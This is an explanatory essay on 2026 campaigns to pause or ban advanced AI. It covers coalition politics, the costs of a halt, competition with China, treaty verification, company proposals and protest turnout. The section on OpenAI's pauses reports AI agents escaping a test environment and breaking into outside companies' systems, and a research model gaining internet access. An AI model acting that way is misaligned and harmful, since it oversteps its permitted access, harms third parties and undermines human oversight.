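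The preamble in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* warns that AI will replace people first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. The section on human control calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Unions that endorsed the declaration have therefore endorsed something close to ControlAI's central demand. It is less clear how much they would do to support that demand, since an organization can endorse 34 principles because it cares deeply about a few of them.

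### Irreplaceable and the October 20 walkout

Irreplaceable tried to build a mass movement around the same mix of concerns. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders founded the group, which launched in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

Irreplaceable sums up its aims as a say, a stake and a slowdown. A say means that ordinary Americans should decide how and where companies use AI, a stake means an economy that benefits everyone, and a slowdown means preventing the development of AI that threatens humanity's existence. The group also says it wants AI that speeds up science and expands creativity, so it does not oppose all AI.

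In the autumn Irreplaceable added a simpler demand, "Freeze AI Now", which would halt AI development until the public and Congress had set rules. The group's petition page opens with warnings from people inside the industry, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Irreplaceable then gives stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance as further reasons, and declares that people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits.

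The October 20 walkout had 18 partner organizations at first and 22 by a later count. They included Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch and several youth organizations, along with the climate, women's and nurses' groups that had joined early. Evitable and Stop the AI Race, which campaign mainly over the risk of human extinction, were also partners. An early list had 22 sites, 19 of them colleges. Students in Boston planned to demand a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Organizers there expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026).

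On the day, activists held rallies in about 50 cities and campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. In San Francisco, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office, a small crowd for the city where the leading companies are based. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race also spoke. Reaching about 50 places two months after launching took substantial organizing, or partners with many existing chapters.

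The urgency of "now" also fits poorly with the group's longer plan. In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, 2026 is for recruiting and 2027 for agreeing on a federal agenda. The group would make AI an election issue in 2028, then push a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days in 2029, with binding rules in law by January 1, 2030. That schedule is sensible for labor law, if perhaps optimistic, but it may be too late if ControlAI is right that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

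### Where the demands conflict

All these groups think that AI companies have too much power and that governments should restrain them. Many also distrust the companies' promises. They disagree about what would count as winning, as some possible outcomes show:

| Outcome | Residents fighting a data center | Union | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer builds in another state | Win | No change | No change |
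| The company pays all its power costs | Partial win | No change | No change |
| A contract limits how an employer uses AI | No change | Win | No change |
| A treaty stops training of more powerful models | Perhaps less construction | Partial win | Win |

A data center that moves from Indiana to Texas, or to another country, no longer threatens the Snyders' pond but can still train the same model. Local opposition helps PauseAI only if it spreads so widely that companies run short of computing power, or if it makes politicians more willing to restrict AI in general.

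A pause could also disappoint workers, because employers have barely begun to use existing models and AI could keep replacing people for years after companies stopped training better ones. PauseAI's proposal would not cover most specialized AI, including much of the software that monitors workers. Unions want rules for how employers use these systems, which would be useful with or without a pause.

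Some demands conflict. If companies pay for new power plants themselves, residents may drop their objections and the companies can build faster. A conservative who wants to keep American AI ahead of China might welcome that bargain, but PauseAI would not.

### Whether a broad alliance helps

Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, argues for a broad alliance by citing the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought earlier campaigns had failed to reach the public because they concerned single weapons and technical details. Activists first put the idea to voters in three state Senate districts in Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried, then passed almost everywhere else it appeared on a ballot. In June 1982 about a million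 people rallied for it in New York. Catholic bishops, retired admirals, unions, pacifists and advocates of balanced budgets all supported it.

Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) also calls for one organized movement against "AI oligarchs". The practical case for an alliance is strong. People worried about extinction have expert support but few voters, while local groups have voters and have already delayed or blocked billions of dollars' worth of construction. Politicians also find it harder to dismiss a movement as a doomsday cult when nurses belong to it, or as selfish neighbors when it includes AI researchers.

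The main argument against a broad alliance is that it may lose sight of extinction. PauseAI's leaders admit that their movement could drift, and its local group in Boise, Idaho, shows how this might happen. Jack Gardner, a rock bassist, and his wife Cathryn, a band teacher, started the group after he discovered that AI companies had used copyrighted music to make songs. It has ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI. PauseAI probably would not have reached those people by talking only about superintelligence, but a good copyright law might satisfy some of them.

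An alliance is also vulnerable to side deals. A government could offer lower electricity bills, protections for children and some help for displaced workers, and many members would have good reason to accept. ControlAI avoids this problem by making only one demand, but it also gives up the additional supporters a coalition could bring.

The nuclear freeze doesn't settle the argument, because its supporters wanted the same thing for different reasons, while much of the AI coalition wants different things. "Freeze AI Now" comes closest to Forsberg's model, much closer than a list of 34 principles, because a nurse and an AI researcher can both support it without agreeing on why.

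How much the original campaign achieved is also debatable. Irreplaceable says that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after the 1982 rally. But the two governments never adopted the freeze, and their treaty eliminating a class of missiles came five years later. Public pressure may have helped, but so did a change of leadership in Moscow. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the conservative writer Rothman (2026) treats the comparison as an embarrassment for the AI campaigners and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

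Forsberg's proposal would have bound both superpowers, and she saw that as one of its advantages. The Boston students asked for a national freeze, which on its own would not stop Chinese companies.

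## The case against a halt, and whether one could be enforced

A freeze that China also joined would still have a price, because people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do.

### What people would lose by waiting

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. If a pause delayed cures by a few years, a patient in his father's position could die before one arrived.

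The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google Brain, compares the campaigns to the scare over nuclear power. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) blames that scare for millions of premature deaths, because countries that built fewer reactors got their power from dirtier sources. The comparison works if the worst AI accident would be about as limited as the worst reactor accident. Ng thinks it would be and the campaigners don't, so the comparison mostly restates their disagreement about risk.

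A rough calculation shows how much depends on that disagreement. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that more advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.24 percentage points. Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would only have to believe that the pause removes a twentieth of that risk.

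A permanent ban does much worse by the same measure. Removing a 5% risk entirely would save 410 million lives on average, but at 20 million lives lost a year, the ban would lose more than that after about 20 years. These figures leave out people not yet born, whose loss would make extinction far worse, and they hold only if the ban or pause works. Still, the lost benefits seem to be a stronger objection to Stop AI's demand than to PauseAI's.

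PauseAI replies that people could keep using AI that stays below its limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives this some support, predicting major changes in the world even if models never improved again. A program using the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks. However, finding software bugs is very different from curing cancer, and PauseAI's limits would have ruled out Mythos Preview too.

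Amodei also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that period couldn't act in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, much of a halt at GPT-4 would have been wasted. But people could use the same argument to put off a halt until there is a model nobody can control, because researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

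A halt would also hurt investors. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story investors were telling about AI. A sudden pause could wipe out much of people's savings, including those of people who have never used a chatbot. This is probably more of a political obstacle to a halt than a good argument against one, since high share prices are a poor reason to risk extinction.

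### China

American companies and policymakers fear that if they slowed down alone, China would take the lead. In an essay about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. It also argued that they have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

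This is a strong argument against the US pausing while China continues. If the American lead is eight months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a one-year pause would give China the lead, but a three-month pause would not. The argument is much weaker against the agreement PauseAI and ControlAI want, which would bind both countries. Chhabra's testimony even helps them a little, because if limited access to chips is what keeps China behind, governments could also enforce a treaty by controlling chips.

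It is harder to see why both the American and Chinese governments would sign. A cap on AI capabilities would let Chinese developers catch up while American ones waited at the cap, which would erase the lead that Anthropic wants to keep. Under a treaty that preserved the lead, for example by continuing to deny China chips, Beijing would have to accept staying behind. Amodei wants a slowdown that keeps the American lead, and he puts coordination with authoritarian governments last in his three-step plan, after embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating among democracies.

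The Toda Peace Institute objects that this order leaves out most of the world. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big jump in capability, and it wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set the testing standards. A UN body might seem fairer to Beijing than a group of American allies. It might also be slow, and slowness is why PauseAI lost faith in ordinary treaty negotiations.

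Stop AI would rather win in the United States first and then help people in China resist their government. The objection about China would still apply in full during the time between those two victories, which may be long.

### How a pause could make things worse

Some opponents think a pause would be worse than doing nothing. Responsible companies would obey it, they argue, leaving development to those who cared least about safety or were best at hiding. Anthropic wants the option of a pause but shares this worry, and warns that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up".

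A pause could also end with a jump. Suppose better methods triple the efficiency of training each year and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year. After a two-year pause, a developer could start a training run with 3² × 2² = 36 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. Without the pause, the industry would have reached the same point gradually, through several generations of models, each giving researchers a chance to notice problems while they were still fairly harmless.

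PauseAI's suggested limits on new hardware and on publishing efficient training methods would reduce the jump in capability when a pause ends, but they would also require controlling much more of computer science. A simpler answer is to raise the limit on training in steps after the pause, so that developers still build the intermediate models. Either way, the same agency would have to stay in charge after the pause, when companies would be most impatient to resume development.

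Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, worries more about who would have the power. Willison (2026) quotes his half-serious proposal that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else have it. Howard says the frontier would then stand still by definition, but not for long, since a second lab could use the model to build a better one. Howard doesn't want a slowdown anyway. He wants self-improving AI to be as open as possible, so that no company gets far ahead of everyone else. The campaigns reasonably answer that making a dangerous technology available to everyone spreads the danger along with the power. They say less about what a government might do with the only legal frontier models during a pause.

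### Whether extinction talk helps the companies

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the premise. She called the 2023 open letter a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom makes AI companies look much more powerful than they are, according to techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that boosters and doomsayers share an exaggerated idea of AI, and that both distract from what companies are doing to people now.

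Some people with very different politics hold a similar view of the companies. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's June proposal was more strategic marketing than a concrete plan. Outlook Business reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, summed up the company's position as "you want the government to save us from... you." The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reported that he has also accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller competitors. Ng makes the same charge against companies that call open-source AI dangerous.

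Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. He thinks companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, and the protest groups agree. Connor Leahy of ControlAI dismisses the companies' risk ratings as marketing, much as Enderle does. So the charge of advertising is a good reason to distrust a company's proposal for a slowdown, but not obviously a reason to distrust people who want governments to shut down the company's research.

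It is also hard to show that concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter and got answers from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, people's unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but most of those who replied had much the same worries as Bender.

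The Internet Governance Project (2026) makes a more technical objection in published research, disputing that recursive self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Anthropic's own figures don't refute this. By May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, but people still chose which problems to work on. In a test on 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. On another 127 moments when the human had chosen well, models beat the human's choice only about 20% of the time. These results are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence about what that will eventually lead to.

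### How inspectors could check a treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted their agreement for governments that don't trust each other, so verification is central to it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe AI.

1. **Count the chips.** So few companies make advanced chips that governments could record each one as it leaves the factory and require owners to report sales. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to find, and owners may have smuggled or resold some of them.
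2. **Find the data centers.** Governments would compare the chip records with electricity use, building permits and satellite images. A large data center draws as much power as a town and gives off a great deal of heat.
3. **Set a limit.** Training takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a developer may not exceed the limit without permission.
4. **Inspect.** Inspectors visit the sites, check that the chips are there and examine records of what they have been doing.

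How easy it is to hide a training run depends mostly on its size. A chip like Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Including cooling, it uses about 1.4 kilowatts. The table shows what a 100-day run would need.

| Operations | Chips | Power | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 34,000 |
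| 10^25 (PauseAI's limit) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,400 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 400 kilowatts | 340 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 40 kilowatts | 34 |

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the first of these. The second would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data center, and the last in a large office. Newer chips do the same work in less space, and a developer could also spread a training run over several buildings, though that would slow the run down.

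Finding the chips isn't enough to enforce a halt, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which activities count as work on capabilities. The simplest rule, they note, would count everything an AI company does. They would exempt some safety research and use by people outside the company, but otherwise err toward counting too much, since companies would relabel whatever they could. They treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That makes their rule easier to apply, but a small experiment can lead to a method that makes every later training run cheaper.

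Inspectors would also have to see things that companies keep secret. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, a practice he compares to bank supervision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, and it would be much greater if the inspectors included Chinese officials. A treaty body would need a way to confirm that a company is obeying the limit without learning how its models work.

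Anthropic agrees that a halt would be hard to verify. *When AI builds itself* warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who continues in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but add that such verification systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations called Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall was more hopeful, calling the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed a short time before, according to Outlook Business.

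On this evidence, governments could probably stop the largest training runs at known companies within a year or two of agreeing to try. Stopping a determined government from training a model in secret would be much harder, and a treaty might have to rely on spies and whistleblowers as well as inspectors.

### Cheaper training

The table assumes today's training methods, which keep improving. Suppose again that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After five years, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22. A dozen H100s could do that in 100 days. Inspectors who at first had to watch a few hundred data centers would then have to find groups of a dozen chips, which could fit in an office.

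More efficient training already makes compute limits less useful. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A treaty limit of 10^26 would not have covered most of them. PauseAI's lower limit of 10^25 might have covered many, but an agency would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would affect more universities and small companies.

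A halt to large training runs would slow these improvements, because researchers need big experiments to find out which methods work at scale. It wouldn't end them, because existing models can already help make them. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best result averaged about 3 times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. Anthropic cautions that these numbers do not translate into savings on real training runs, but companies could keep doing this kind of work during a pause.

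Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. This closes a gap, but inspectors would find the research restrictions hardest to check, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a whiteboard and a few chips, and publish it anonymously.

A treaty would probably delay advanced AI, perhaps by several years, with each additional year requiring more intrusive controls. PauseAI can accept this if researchers use the years well. It is a more serious problem for a permanent ban, which would have to be enforced even after almost anyone could afford to train such a system.

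### What OpenAI's pauses showed

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

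The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly, choose which work to stop and survive the delay. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also built tools that inspectors might find useful, including a new system that monitors what models do during training and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An agency could ask for something similar at every large data center, though it would have to trust that the company hadn't tampered with the system.

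OpenAI's two-week pause shows much less about a general halt. The company chose when to start and end it, and spent it mostly fixing security problems, which engineers can finish. Nobody knows what it would mean to finish alignment work. The pause was also too short for investors to leave or for a rival to get far ahead.

The pauses didn't spread either. In August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right, but every company in a race has a reason to think its own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had written in June that a pause by one lab would change who was in front without creating the wider discussion that is missing. If a rival takes the lead, the danger stays about the same.

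### Limits the companies might accept

Anthropic's June proposal comes closest to what the marchers in San Francisco wanted. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Such a pause would involve several well-funded labs in more than one country, with agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic promised to help build the verification systems, but until they exist, its conditional promise does not require it to slow down.

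Fortune (2026) reported that the employees behind the July petition asked Washington for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a halt. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends this request, arguing that governments and companies won't manage to coordinate in an emergency unless they have prepared for it. By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were in turn calling on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

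On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They also accept campaigners' frequent argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. But ControlAI wants a law that forbids superintelligence, while OpenAI wants companies to agree on when they may move closer to it.

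Any such limit needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's plan, a company would not let its models' perplexity fall below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor the models well enough.

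A perplexity limit would fix one weakness of a limit on computing power. A company that found a way to train with fewer chips would still reach the perplexity limit at the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but isn't sure it is the right measure.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two problems that Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, and they could use the time to find better ways to train. He cites OpenAI's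 data, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so three years of improvement would take nearly six. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a cap would put all their effort into methods the cap doesn't cover. A halt would also need a limit on reinforcement learning, and to enforce that limit, inspectors would still have to know what the chips are doing.

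## How large the movement is and who pays for it

Even the largest protests against advanced AI are small. Most of the measurable growth has been in London, while turnout at American protests has fluctuated. The turnout figures below come from reporters, organizers and their critics, not the police.

### American crowds

The largest San Francisco crowd with a published count gathered in March 2026. Torrez and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) each reported about an eighth as many people at the rallies in September and October. Pho and Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) both reported more than 100 at the November protest outside Anthropic, though Focal News published a day later and may not have made its own count.

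| Date | Event | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2026 | March past AI companies, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Press, Tech Newsday |
| August 10, 2026 | Lobby occupation, Washington | More than 30 | Press, Wilkins |
| September 17, 2026 | Rally outside Dreamforce, San Francisco | About two dozen | Reporter, Torrez |
| October 20, 2026 | Rally outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | Reporter, KQED |
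| November 19, 2026 | Rally outside Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | Reporter, Pho |

It is unclear from these numbers whether the movement is growing. The October rally was one of about 50 that day. If the others were the same size, roughly 1,200 people took part nationwide, more than at any single AI protest so far. That is a guess based on one city's rally, which was held on a college campus at lunchtime and could easily have been larger or smaller than the others.

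### British crowds

Attendance figures for British protests go back further and show much faster growth. PauseAI's first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two people, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK. That October, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations in seven places in six countries, including London. AI safety protests were still small at the time. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, writes that his chapter's biggest protest before mid-2025 drew fewer than 50 people.

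| Date | Event | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's office, London | 2 | Organizer |
| November 2023 | PauseAI protest | About 20 | Critic's estimate |
| May 2024 | PauseAI protest | About 20 | Critic's estimate |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind's office, London | A few dozen, perhaps 75 | Reporter and critic |
| February 28, 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London | 300 at its peak, 500 over the day | Reporter and organizer |
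| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI march to Downing Street, London | About 1,000 | Press |
| December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug march, London | Hundreds | Press |

People who were at the February march disagree widely about its size. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and also reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterward. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands of other people". Miller said the crowd was too large for anyone to see all at once, so his own estimate was highly uncertain.

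The reported turnout of 1,000 on November 21 seems about right, but the protest was in London, so it isn't evidence of American growth. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, describes about 1,000 mostly young people walking from the BBC to Downing Street in a protest organized by PauseAI UK. Mills gives the same figure for what PauseAI called its largest rally yet. The round number in both reports could have come from the organizers.

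Several hundred people attended a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm on December 5, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Swedish news service Omni. Extinction Rebellion held its smaller London march the same day.

### The claim that attendance doubles every seven months

Miller writes that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

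If marches keep doubling in size every seven months, one that starts with 200 people, as in San Francisco, would take 86 months, or just over seven years, to reach a million. Growth on that scale is 5,000-fold, or about 12.3 doublings. Starting from London's 1,000, it would take almost six years, until the autumn of 2032. Even if the trend holds, this should discourage anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030.

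In the comments on Miller's post, a sympathetic critic doubted that there was a trend. About half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug, which campaigns about the present harms of AI, so the critic estimated that only about 150 had come to demand a pause. That made the turnouts roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years. Miller replied that the criticisms were "basically valid" and that he hadn't meant anyone to take the specific figure of seven months seriously. He thought 150 was too low because many people had come for both causes, and he still maintained that the protests were growing faster and faster.

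The November rally was held after this exchange. The table shows how much the answer depends on which February count is used. It assumes 20 people for November 2023 and 1,000 for November 2026.

| Count for February 2026 | Doubling time before February | Doubling time after February |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 300 | 7.2 months | 5.0 months |
| 500 | 6.0 months | 8.7 months |

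Growth sped up sharply in 2026 according to the lowest count but slowed down according to the highest. Miller's figure of seven months fits the middle row for the years before February, but only if Pull the Plug's supporters are counted as PauseAI's.

Even with better counts, turnout at these protests would be a poor measure of growth. Miller says turnout always depends heavily on how much work the organizers put in, and that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy. In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a warning by the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, PauseAI UK got more attention in two weeks than in the previous three years. The November crowd may reflect that burst of publicity more than steady growth. A handful of protests with different partners, budgets and news coverage is too little evidence to estimate an underlying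 growth rate, let alone to conclude that the rate will last through another ten doublings.

Miller also describes a scenario in which a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a pause. The critic noted that steady doubling would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd by 100. He gave the doubling a 50% chance of continuing, a big enough disaster a 10% chance, and a government response a 10% chance, for a combined chance of 0.5%.

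Miller objected that the last two numbers aren't independent, because a government would be quite likely to act after such a disaster. He put the chance of the disaster itself at 30%. If "quite likely" means 50%, the answer rises to 7.5%. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs, and changing two of them changes the result fifteenfold.

### Members, chapters and staff

Foot says tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September. Signing up takes much less effort than marching. Even if the number was only 20,000, the November crowd was one-twentieth as large.

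Far fewer people do the regular work. Before the surge, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. He would like 10,000 dedicated volunteers, each giving five hours a month. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world at about 20% with his current staff, or 50% with a staff of ten.

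| Group | Branches | Regular workers and volunteers | Wider support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | More than 15 national groups | A small paid team; in Britain, about 20 regular volunteers | About 200 applications to volunteer a month in mid-2026 |
| PauseAI US | 20 to 30 local groups | 10 volunteers in Boise | 500 petition signatures in Boise |
| ControlAI | Work in four countries; local chapters starting in the US | About three full-time staff on the British Parliament, one employee in Canada | More than 30,000 users of its message tools by January 2026 |
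| Stop AI | Mainly the San Francisco area | Volunteers and a leadership council | About 20 supporters at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial |

PauseAI US provides the clearest evidence of American growth. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Miami Herald, said it had 30 active local groups, up from five in 2025. The group's own recruitment notice lists 20 cities, so the larger figure may include groups that were only just starting. If Boise's ten volunteers are typical, 30 groups would have about 300 volunteers. A sixfold increase in groups in about a year is fast, but the total is still small for a country of more than 330 million people.

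PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Paying members are a better sign of commitment than email sign-ups, and they make a chapter less dependent on grants.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Worry about AI is far more common than protest against it. The Quinnipiac result below comes from the Miami Herald report, and the Gallup and Economist/YouGov results come from Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. Two polls from 2025 asked questions closer to the campaigns' concerns or gave more detail about their samples.

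| Pollster | Date | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 50% more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life; 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute | September and October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% want no superhuman AI until developers prove it safe and controllable, or want none ever |
| Quinnipiac University | Reported in May 2026 | US adults | 55% see AI as a force for harm rather than good |
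| Gallup | Reported in May 2026 | People aged 14 to 29 | 18% feel hopeful about AI |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | Americans | More than 70% think AI is advancing too quickly |

In the Economist/YouGov poll, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. That nine-point gap is small for an American political issue, which helps explain why ControlAI thinks it can recruit from both parties.

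People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support a pause, though. They may want a treaty, rules about chatbots for children, or just an employer who stops adding new software every month. The Future of Life Institute's question comes closest to the demands of PauseAI and ControlAI, but it is easy to read too much into the result. The 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The condition "until it is safe" is also easy to accept because it leaves out what people would give up while they wait. The institute is also PauseAI's largest funder and was about to launch its own call for a ban.

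The poll that Stop AI cites on limiting how powerful models can become did mention a drawback, the risk of falling behind China, so it is better evidence that many Americans would support some kind of cap. It doesn't show whether they would support inspectors in data centers or limits on published research.

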